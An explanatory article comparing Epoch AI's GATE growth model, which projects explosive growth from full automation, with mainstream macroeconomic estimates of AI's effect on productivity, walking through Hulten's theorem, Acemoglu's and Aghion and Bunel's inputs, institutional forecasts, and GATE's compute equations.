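# How AI forecasting groups' growth models differ from mainstream macroeconomic models

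## What are the two kinds of model, and how far apart are their answers?

A growth model is a set of equations that relates an economy's output to inputs such as labour, machinery and technology. Since 2023, many economists at universities, banks and public bodies have used such models to estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth. Most expect it to add between a few hundredths of a percentage point and two points a year over the next decade or so. AI forecasting groups, which are research organisations outside academic economics that mainly predict the course of AI, have also built growth models, and theirs show much faster growth. The best known is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025 by Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI progress. In GATE, spending on chips and research leads to the automation of all human work, and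 the world economy eventually grows by about 30% a year.

The economist Tom Cunningham compares fourteen estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Daron Acemoglu of MIT has the lowest, at 0.07 points a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects 0.25 to 0.6 points. Estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a fiscal research group at the University of Pennsylvania, are slightly below the OECD's range, while Goldman Sachs's is well above it, at about 1.5. Two others are 2.5 and 2.8. The next are 18, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from GATE.

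| Estimate | What the figure measures | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Extra total factor productivity growth, US | Ten years | 0.07 points a year at most |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Extra growth in productivity and GDP, US | To 2035 | 0.15 points a year |
| IMF (2025) | Extra productivity growth, Europe | Five years | 0.2 points a year |
| OECD (2024) | Extra total factor productivity growth, US | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
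| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Extra labour productivity growth, US | Ten years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Whole growth rate of output | Full automation within 20 years | About 18% a year |
| GATE (2025) | Whole growth rate of world output | By 2035, default settings | About 30% a year |

These figures measure different things over different periods. A percentage-point gain is an addition to a growth rate, so an economy that speeds up from 2% to 2.5% has gained half a point. Cunningham's column is headed "annual excess growth", but its two largest entries, 18% and 30%, are total growth rates that include the ordinary 2% or 3%. The IMF's figure covers five years in Europe, while Goldman Sachs's covers a decade that starts only once businesses have widely adopted the technology.

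Putting the figures in the same units does little to close the gap, though. Ten years at the top of the OECD's range would leave productivity about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, compared doubling times. At the roughly 3% growth the world has averaged since 1900, the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30%, it doubles every two or three. He called the faster case "explosive growth", a term still in use.

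The 30% is also not meant as a forecast. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not the institute's own predictions. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, two of his collaborators, Potlogea and Ho (2025), call the model's default figure of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to turn out correct. They do defend the qualitative result that, under a wide range of settings, growth speeds up a great deal as automation spreads. GATE's makers therefore doubt its dates, whereas the OECD intends its estimate for the coming decade.

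### The parts that both kinds of model share

Most of the machinery is common property. At the centre of nearly every growth model stands a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Think of a bakery. The ovens are its capital, meaning equipment and buildings that people have produced and that go on yielding output for years; the bakers' hours are its labour. A common textbook form is

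Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If a better schedule gets more loaves from the same ovens and the same hours, A has gone up. For small changes, the growth of output equals the growth of A plus 0.3 times the growth of capital plus 0.7 times the growth of labour. So if output grows by 2%, capital by 2% and labour by 0.5%, then 0.6 points come from capital and 0.35 from labour, and the remaining 1.05 points are TFP growth.

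Under the same formula, a gain in TFP leads to a larger gain in labour productivity (output per worker), because higher TFP makes investment more attractive and capital grows as well. Once capital has caught up with output, each point of TFP growth yields 1/0.7, or about 1.4, points of growth in output per worker. According to Cunningham, the OECD gives its estimate in both forms, as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. The ratio between them is roughly what the formula implies.

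A task-based model breaks production into many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. In the bakery, a mixer takes over the kneading while someone still drives the van. Both AI forecasting groups and mainstream macroeconomists usually model AI this way.

The value of automating a task depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use only 0.5% more of it relative to the other. Suppose that baking (B) and delivery (D) each make up half of costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1/B + 1/D). If machines make baking practically unlimited and deliveries stay the same, output can only double. If the idle bakers then switch to delivery, deliveries double too, and output levels off at four times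 its starting level. Economists call this drag from the unimproved task a bottleneck or Baumol effect, after William Baumol. With an elasticity above one, output would have no ceiling.

The optimists' model, GATE, assumes an elasticity close to that of a more conventional model. Potlogea and Ho report that GATE's default substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 under the standard formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 in its more conventional task-based model. This difference is too small to be the main reason for a gap between half a point and 30%.

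The last tool is semi-endogenous growth. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because people do research, and "semi" means that each further advance takes more research than the one before. In a simple version, the growth rate of technology, A, equals a constant times research effort divided by A. If effort stays the same and the first doubling of technology takes ten years, the next takes twenty. Research effort has to keep growing to keep the growth rate constant, so a single increase in effort raises the long-run level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Korinek, Jones and colleagues apply this rule to the economy's whole stock of ideas. They find that AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in their most extreme scenario, partly because physical tasks hold research back. GATE applies the rule only to the efficiency of AI hardware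 and software, and leaves out technical progress elsewhere in the economy.

### How the forecasting groups came to model growth

The forecasting groups started by asking when "transformative" AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) compared machine learning with several biological benchmarks to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Her estimates centred on the 2050s. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says she was right about the importance of scale but that the date is no longer plausible.

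Her colleague Davidson brought economic growth into this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) assessed the chance that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. In 2023 he combined the two lines of work in a second report for Open Philanthropy, which uses Cotra's framework in a model where AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, as it explained in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Later that year Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a review of the economic arguments for and against explosive growth, and GATE followed in 2025.

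*GATE* (2025) joins three modules in a loop. In the AI development module, spending on chips, chip factories and data centres adds computing power, while hardware research gets more computing power from each dollar and software research gets more from each calculation. The result is effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The automation module divides effective compute between training bigger systems, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running finished systems (inference), which supplies "digital workers" to do those tasks. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people, capital and an optional fixed factor such as land to produce output. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker acting for a representative household, splits the output between consumption and investment, and part of the investment goes back into AI.

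The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or about 6% to 60% a year. The 30% in Cunningham's table is one point in that wide range.

Digital workers drive these rates because an economy can build more of them. In the bakery, a third oven is of little use to two bakers, and in most growth models capital runs into the same diminishing returns because the number of workers rises only with the population. Building digital workers removes this limit. In the production function above, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and the extra output can be used to build more of both. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, says the model produces faster growth by letting labour accumulate, while complementary tasks, adjustment costs and physical limits slow that growth.

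Epoch AI seems not to have replaced GATE since. *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's running list of its work in the field, contains no new version among the items from May to October 2026. It does include a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell that gives a reason to expect slower progress. Trammell argues that even after AI has automated research, progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results.

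### Three kinds of mainstream model

"Mainstream macroeconomics" covers at least three kinds of work, and only some of it sets out to answer the question that GATE does.

Most of the small numbers in Cunningham's table are estimates of how much more productive AI will make an economy over the next ten years, given what the technology can do now or will probably do soon. The researchers estimate how much work AI affects, how much of that work firms will find it profitable to hand over to AI, and how much they will save by doing so. Several acknowledge that this approach leaves things out. According to Cunningham, the IMF team stopped at five years because their framework does not capture long-term transformation. The Penn Wharton group warns that its figure ignores new products and changes in quality.

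Central banks and budget offices also need a productivity estimate, but mainly as a starting point for studying inflation, interest rates and public debt. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for ten years and traced the effects through industries that buy from one another. GDP ended up almost 30% higher, or about 2.5 points of extra growth a year. Cunningham's table includes this result with the others, but the 1.5 points came from earlier work, including the Goldman Sachs report. The result therefore shows what would follow if those earlier estimates were right, and isn't separate evidence for them.

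The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has an even narrower task. CBO (2026) projects the budget and the economy over ten years, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. In its projection, wider use of generative AI raises productivity growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, according to the Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan, while an ageing population slows economic growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO also estimates a roughly two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year up to the end of 2036. A budget office has to give Congress a central projection for the debt, and a transformation that it considers possible but unlikely would barely change that projection.

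GATE most closely resembles long-run growth theory. Theorists ask under what conditions automation could raise growth permanently, or even without limit, but they usually don't say when this would happen. Their conclusions differ. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, surveying this literature in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), find that AI could in principle produce a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without bound, but that the sectors hardest to improve hold it back in practice. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar view based on an elasticity of substitution below one. Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors find that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

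### Shared people and six differences

Some economists move between the two camps. Korinek co-authored the 18% estimate and gave feedback on GATE. Jones also gave feedback on GATE, which draws on semi-endogenous growth models based on his 1995 work. He has since stressed the "weak links" that could prevent an acceleration. Andrei Potlogea helped develop GATE while lecturing in economics at the University of Edinburgh. He and Ho describe it as a standard macroeconomic model with AI engineering added.

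An ordinary task-based model can produce very fast growth if the assumptions about AI are strong enough. Korinek, Jones and colleagues showed this in scenarios published by the research institute of Anthropic, an AI company. They ran one model three times, varying how much work AI affects, how widely people use it, how large the gains are and how far it replaces workers. In the modest case, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the estimates from Acemoglu and the OECD. It is 8.3% higher in the middle case and 32% higher in the extreme case, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The team attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, so they cannot settle who is right.

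*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveys academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expects US growth of 2.5% a year, which is slightly above official baselines and far below GATE's projections. The disagreement is more between models than between people, and it comes from six modelling choices.

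- **Computing power.** GATE tracks it as an input in its own right. Korinek, Jones and colleagues count it with the rest of capital.
- **Full automation.** In GATE any task eventually becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation. The ten-year estimates cover only the part of today's work that AI can plausibly take over within the period.
- **Investment rules.** GATE's planner decides how much the whole world invests in AI, with an eye to the eventual payoff. Many mainstream models have no such decision in them.
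- **Time horizon.** GATE follows the economy through to full automation, which may take decades. Mainstream estimates mostly stop after five or ten years.
- **Simulated ranges.** Davidson's 2023 report used Monte Carlo simulation, running its model many times with inputs drawn at random from assumed ranges. The OECD worked with five scenarios.
- **Fit to past data.** Every modeller has to choose numbers for the equations, a step known as calibration. Economists who study the next decade can lean on measured cost savings and on the spread of earlier technologies, whereas nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do all the work.

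## How do mainstream economists forecast AI's effect on growth?

Most mainstream forecasts for the next ten years multiply together their estimates of exposure, take-up and savings. The justification for this shortcut is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose that bookkeeping accounts for 10% of a bakery's costs and that new software makes it 20% cheaper. The bakery's total costs then fall by 10% × 20%, or 2%. Hulten showed that the same multiplication gives the gain in TFP for a whole economy:

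TFP gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

If savings differ across tasks, the forecaster multiplies each task's share of GDP by its saving and adds the results. The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output).

Cheaper bookkeeping may also let the bookkeeper spend more time at the counter, lower the price of bread, and lead customers to buy more of it. The formula can leave out these side effects when the changes are small. In a competitive economy, workers and equipment are already doing the jobs in which they are worth most, so an extra hour of work is worth about as much in one job as in another, and moving a few hours between jobs gains almost nothing. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to measure.

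### Acemoglu's four numbers

The best-known application to AI is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which breaks each of the formula's two terms into two factors. The share of GDP affected is the share of work exposed to AI (work that AI could largely do) multiplied by the fraction of that work that firms can profitably hand over within ten years. The cost saving is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of total costs.

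Acemoglu estimated exposure to AI using ratings from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate how much of the work in each of 19,265 tasks AI could take over. Their ratings allow for software that developers might later build on top of language models. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work, weighted occupations by their total wages, and estimated that 20% of the economy is exposed.

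The 23% share of tasks where AI would be profitable comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. For the remaining tasks, AI would have cost more than it saved. Acemoglu had no equivalent figure for language models, so he applied this one to all AI, which he acknowledges is a significant leap.

The labour saving is the average of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT let people finish short office writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, an AI assistant let customer service staff resolve queries 14% faster. The average is 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%. The whole calculation is

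0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Costs fall by 14.4% in 4.6% of the economy, which raises total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or between 0.06 and 0.07 percentage points a year.

Some accounts give a slightly higher total of 0.71%, the figure in the abstract of the April 2024 draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The final version, Acemoglu (2025) in *Economic Policy*, has 0.66%. Labour's share of costs seems to explain the change, since the same calculation with 57% instead of 53.5% gives 0.71%.

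Acemoglu regards even 0.66% as an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In these tasks, success is obvious and depends on only a few things, as in boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard for AI to learn because many circumstances matter and nobody has a large record of correct answers. He classifies about 73% of exposed work as easy and assumes a labour saving of only 7% on the rest, which lowers the total to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, which he made by halving the customer service result.

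Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years if investment responds modestly, and by up to 1.56% if AI sets off an investment boom.

### Ten times the answer from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different inputs into the same formula and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and the future of work, compares the two sets of inputs in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and shows the result as each of his inputs is replaced in turn.

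| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Part of it that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the most difference to the forecast, but Aghion and Bunel's evidence for their estimate is thin. Of the three studies they reviewed, two, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, found that just under 20% of work is exposed. The third looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of at individual tasks, and found about 60% for the United States. Aghion and Bunel chose the 60%, and assumed that the exposed share of tasks is about the same as the exposed share of GDP.

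Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that were worth automating at the AI prices of the time, so keeping it fixed for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, a rate estimated by Epoch AI researchers, which would make about half of exposed tasks profitable to automate within ten years. Acemoglu knew of this estimate but left it out of his main calculation. He argues that cheaper chips lower the cost of automating a task by much less than 22% a year, because firms also have to pay for programming and data. When he lets the total cost fall by 10% a year, the profitable share rises to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

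Estimates of the saving on labour depend on which experiments economists include. Aghion and Bunel add a third, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task 56% faster. They also use a later, higher result from the customer service study. Acemoglu uses the programming result only as a check because the task was narrow.

Aghion and Bunel's "median" estimate of 0.68 points a year comes from one chosen set of inputs, rather than from the middle of a distribution. Their formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year across the range of inputs they consider plausible. They also made estimates by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as earlier technologies did. A repeat of electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year, and a repeat of the digital boom in the United States around 2000 would add 0.8.

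Even with very optimistic inputs, the formula gives a result far below 30%. In the MIT Stone Center's comparison, the extreme scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues yields 2.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

### The estimates from public institutions

Three institutions have used versions of this approach to make their own estimates, and all three focus more on how quickly firms adopt AI.

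The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate comes from Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). Arnon uses the same task ratings as Acemoglu but finds twice as much exposure, 40% instead of 20%. In these ratings, Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups, each scored between 0 and 1. The middle group, scored 0.5, contains tasks for which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, and so left out the whole group. If Arnon is right, correcting this alone would roughly double Acemoglu's 0.66%, putting it well above Acemoglu's upper bound.

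Arnon also assumes that workers will adopt AI about as quickly as earlier major workplace technologies. Typically, 40% to 50% of workers use such a technology after ten years, and adoption then slows. Arnon therefore projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade. TFP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than without AI, but growth would return almost to its old rate.

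In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD's Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) work industry by industry and adjust the direct gain for two effects. The first is that cheaper services in one industry lower costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total gain. The second is the Baumol effect, which reduces the total gain.

In a later OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues assume a 30% gain on each task. They count the whole gain as TFP, on the grounds that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office. Acemoglu counts only the labour part, which reduces his 27% gain to 14.4%. Instead of the share of tasks that AI can do profitably, Filippucci and colleagues use the share of firms that will have AI in their core business by 2034. Adoption follows the path of electricity in their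 slow case and of mobile phones in their fast case. The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and gives a gain of up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, compared with 0.6 in the 2024 version.

In his speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), estimated how much AI could raise productivity growth in the euro area. According to The Star's *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026), his estimate was at least 1.5 percentage points in total over ten years if AI spreads as the internet did, and more than 4 if adoption continues at today's pace and reaches at least half of the economy.

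| Estimate | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arnon (Penn Wharton), US | 40% of GDP exposed; 23% of that profitable at first; labour saving of 25%, rising to 40% over several decades | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD), US | 10% to 80% of tasks exposed, depending on the industry; 30% to 60% of firms using AI in core work by 2034; 30% gain per task | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity a year |
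| Lane (ECB), euro area | Adoption as slow as the internet's, or as fast as today's | 1.5 to over 4 points of productivity in total over ten years |

The IMF's *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a five-year estimate within the same range and projects larger gains in richer countries.

Economists who don't use the task formula get similar answers. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors start from past investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to a talk summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, they expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 in Europe. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that computers and the internet contributed 1 to 1.5 points a year during the US boom of the 1990s, so the top of the OECD's range for AI is about as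 large as that contribution.

### What the formula does well

The formula has only a few inputs, and researchers can measure each one, so a reader can find exactly where two economists disagree. For example, Arnon traced most of his difference with Acemoglu to one group of tasks in one dataset. This is rarely possible with a model that has dozens of interacting equations.

Evidence from firms also provides a rough check. With Acemoglu's inputs, a typical firm that used AI for all of its exposed work would cut its costs by 20% × 14.4%, or about 3%. With Aghion and Bunel's, it would cut them by nearly 14%. Gambacorta and Weiss, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To account for the possibility that better-run firms adopt AI first, they predicted each European firm's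 adoption from that of similar American firms. They found that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4%. Another survey, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found no significant overall difference in productivity between firms that use AI and those that don't.

Both results are closer to Acemoglu's inputs than to Aghion and Bunel's. But probably few of these firms were using AI for everything it could help with, so the results are better evidence of AI's effect in the early years of adoption than of its full effect.

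### The objection that AI keeps improving

Critics object that this method treats AI as a one-time improvement, in which a firm adopts a tool and the work becomes 27% cheaper, with no further gains. The 27% comes from experiments with AI systems from around 2023, including a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. The OECD's G7 study also bases exposure to AI on 2023 language models, with or without extra software built around them.

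Research on earlier automation suggests that this leaves out most of the benefit. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost about the same, so it gains little from the switch itself. Most of the gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in their historical data.

As a rough calculation, suppose machines take over Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy, and their productivity then grows 5 percentage points a year faster than that of the people who used to do the work. By Hulten's formula, that adds 4.6% × 5%, or 0.23 percentage points, to annual growth, more than three times Acemoglu's whole estimate. The contribution would shrink over time if the elasticity of substitution is below one, because the automated tasks would make up a smaller share of spending as they got cheaper.

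Acemoglu acknowledges this channel, which he calls the deepening of automation, but sets it aside because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that earlier machines took over. That is a weak reason, since the tasks that AI takes over this year will already be automated next year. The methods behind language models are also improving robots and fraud detection, where machines already do much of the work.

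He leaves out new tasks and products as well. He accepts that these could bring larger gains than savings on existing work, but he doubts that the AI industry is trying to create them. He also omits faster science, which he considers unlikely to have large effects within ten years. Aghion and Bunel exclude the automation of research too, so they describe their estimate as a possible lower bound. Lane told his audience that AI would have its greatest impact if it sped up innovation.

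The objection applies less to some estimates. Arnon lets the saving on labour rise from 25% to 40%, and Aghion and Bunel let computing get cheaper. One of the OECD's 2024 scenarios combines AI with robotics, so that manual work benefits too. But in all of these the forecaster decides in advance how far AI will improve, whereas in GATE that depends on how much the economy invests in AI.

### The reply that firms adopt slowly

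Economists mainly reply that better AI won't raise productivity much within ten years if firms are slow to use it. Electricity took about thirty years to make factories more productive. Early electrified factories kept the old layout, in which one central shaft drove all the machines. The gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that digital technologies similarly bring little productivity growth for at least twenty years. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019.

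Recent surveys partly support this. ECB economists found that AI has spread quickly, with more than 70% of euro area firms using it by the end of 2025. But very few used it intensively, only 7% according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, which cites the same survey. Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *AI can boost productivity*, stress that the benefits appear only when firms actually use the tools.

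Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a small effect in the first few years, but a weaker reason to expect one over the whole decade, because the speed of adoption depends partly on what AI can do. A tool that drafts emails saves a firm little unless the firm reorganises its work around it, whereas a system that could do a whole job would need less reorganisation and would be worth much more. Arnon's own data suggest that generative AI was already spreading somewhat faster in 2024 than personal computers and the internet had at the same stage. In Lane's range, faster adoption alone raises the gain from 1.5 points to more than 4. Slow adoption also only postpones the gains, without changing their eventual size.

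### Why the formula works only for small changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small improvements. Suppose baking and delivery each make up half of a bakery's costs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If bakers become 2% more productive, the cost of baking falls by just under 2%, and the theorem gives a total gain of 0.98%. The true gain, once staff have moved to wherever they are most useful, is 0.99%.

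If bakers become twice as productive, the cost of baking halves. The formula then gives a gain of 25%, but output rises by 37%. If baking becomes free, the formula gives 50%, but output quadruples. Measuring the improvement by output per hour instead of cost makes the formula overstate the gain. Doubling productivity then counts as a 100% improvement, so the formula gives 50% instead of the true 37%. The two measures give similar results only for small changes.

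The formula fails because it keeps each task's share of the economy fixed. As baking gets cheaper, it makes up less of the bakery's costs and delivery makes up more, so moving staff from baking to delivery becomes valuable. A forecaster could apply the formula one year at a time and update the shares, but would then need to know the elasticity of substitution and how much firms will invest, which the formula was meant to make unnecessary.

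The error is negligible for Acemoglu's estimate, because a 14% saving on less than 5% of the economy is a small change, but it is significant for full automation. Even if AI did all of the economy's work at no cost, the formula would give 100% × 100%, or a single doubling of TFP. The formula also gives only a change in the level of TFP, which forecasters divide by ten to get an annual figure, so the method cannot show growth speeding up.

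Acemoglu writes that he cannot completely rule out a rapid transformation of the whole economy, but that there is no evidence of one so far and his paper does not address it. His underlying model describes an economy at a single point in time and includes a condition that keeps output finite. Without that condition, he explains, output could be used to make machines, the machines could produce more output, and the total could become infinite. GATE's fast growth comes from a similar loop, with digital workers in place of machines.

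## Why treat computing power as a separate input to production?

In GATE, the economy can build digital workers much as it builds machines, by adding computing power. Most growth models count chips as capital, along with offices and lorries. GATE treats them separately because they get cheaper and wear out much faster than other capital. Unlike other capital, they can also be used to train better AI, which then takes over more kinds of work.

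### From dollars to effective compute

GATE measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Epoch AI built the model, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Each dollar spent on the chip therefore buys roughly 10^18 operations a year.

Effective compute adjusts this count for better software. If a new method gets the same result with half the arithmetic, each existing chip counts as two. In symbols,

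C = Q × S

where C is effective compute, Q is the computing power of all the chips in use, and S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025. *GATE* gives these default starting values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Chip stock, in operations a year | 10^28 |
| H | Hardware efficiency: operations a year from one dollar of new chips | 10^18 |
| S | Software efficiency | 1 |
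| g_S | Growth rate of software efficiency | 0.70 a year |
| g_H | Growth rate of hardware efficiency | 0.275 a year |
| δ | Share of the chip stock lost each year | 0.30 |

The law of motion, which is the rule for how effective compute changes over time, has three terms:

change in C per year = (g_S × C) − (δ × C) + (I × H × S)

Better software raises the value of the whole stock, failing chips reduce it, and new chips add to it. I is the number of dollars' worth of new chips that the economy installs each year. Dividing everything by C gives the growth rate:

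growth rate of C = g_S − δ + (I × H) ÷ Q

Suppose that software efficiency doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 0.69, and that nobody buys new chips. If chips stop working at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, effective compute grows at 0.69 − 0.30 = 0.39, or about 48% a year. After one year, 74 of every 100 chips still work, but each does the job of two, so together they match 148 of the original chips. After two years, 55 chips remain and match about 220.

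Hardware efficiency, H, appears only in the last term, next to spending on new chips, because a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in a data centre. Suppose a firm's chips supply 100 units of computing power, and each year it loses 30% of its computing power and buys 30 new units. If software efficiency doubles, the firm immediately has the equivalent of 200 units. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, the same budget buys 60 new units, and the firm has 130 at the end of the year. Its computing power continues to rise towards 200 units, reaching 190 after about six and a half years.

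Golub, in his review for Epoch AI, calls this difference critical and says he knows of no earlier model that includes it. Growth economists, however, have long separated progress that arrives only with new machines from progress that also improves old ones, and GATE applies that distinction to AI.

### Research makes both kinds of efficiency grow

The growth rates of software and hardware efficiency depend on research spending:

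g_S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^(λ_S)

g_H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^(λ_H)

R is yearly research spending on software or hardware. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending helps, φ (phi) sets how much harder each further advance is, and θ (theta) is a constant set to match today's growth rate. The equation is the semi-endogenous rule from growth theory.

By default, λ is 0.14 for both software and hardware, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of efficiency by only about a tenth. φ is 0.32 for software and 0.077 for hardware, so each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by 20% for software and 5% for hardware. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, the economy has to multiply its research budget by 4.9 each time software efficiency doubles and by about 1.5 each time hardware efficiency doubles.

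GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level and hardware efficiency at 100,000 times. It multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by the fraction of the distance to the cap that remains, measured in factors of ten. For example, when software is 100 times more efficient than in 2025, it is halfway to its cap, so its efficiency grows at half the rate the research equation alone would give.

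Under these rules, the effective compute of a firm or economy that buys no chips keeps growing 48% a year only if research spending rises almost fivefold every year. If spending stays flat, software gains no longer make up for the 30% yearly loss of chips after a little over four years. By then effective compute has nearly doubled, but it shrinks from that point on, so software gains can't replace investment for long.

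### The costs and limits of building more

Buying chips faster pushes up their cost. A new chip factory takes about two years to build, and the machines inside it come from a few specialised suppliers. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises with the speed of expansion. At its default settings, the cost of each new unit of computing power, as a multiple of the list price, is

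((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

where x is the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. GATE uses a much gentler formula for other capital.

| Purchases in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost of chips, relative to list price | Cost of other capital, relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |

Even replacing the 30% of chips that fail each year costs more than twice the list price. Epoch AI assumed a power of four because ordinary capital has a power of two in the model and the chip supply chain is clearly harder to expand.

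GATE's starting values seem to imply a still larger premium. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the starting stock of 10^28 is worth only $10 billion at list price, yet the model starts with $200 billion a year of spending on chips. Under the formula, that spending buys chips with a list price of about $13 billion, a roughly fifteenfold premium. The premium is this large because Epoch AI started from estimates of at least 10^29 operations a year for the world's chips and cautiously divided by ten, since AI developers could not use all of them. Without that division, the premium would be about fourfold. The adjustment cost therefore partly compensates for a low estimate of the stock, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of real bottlenecks.

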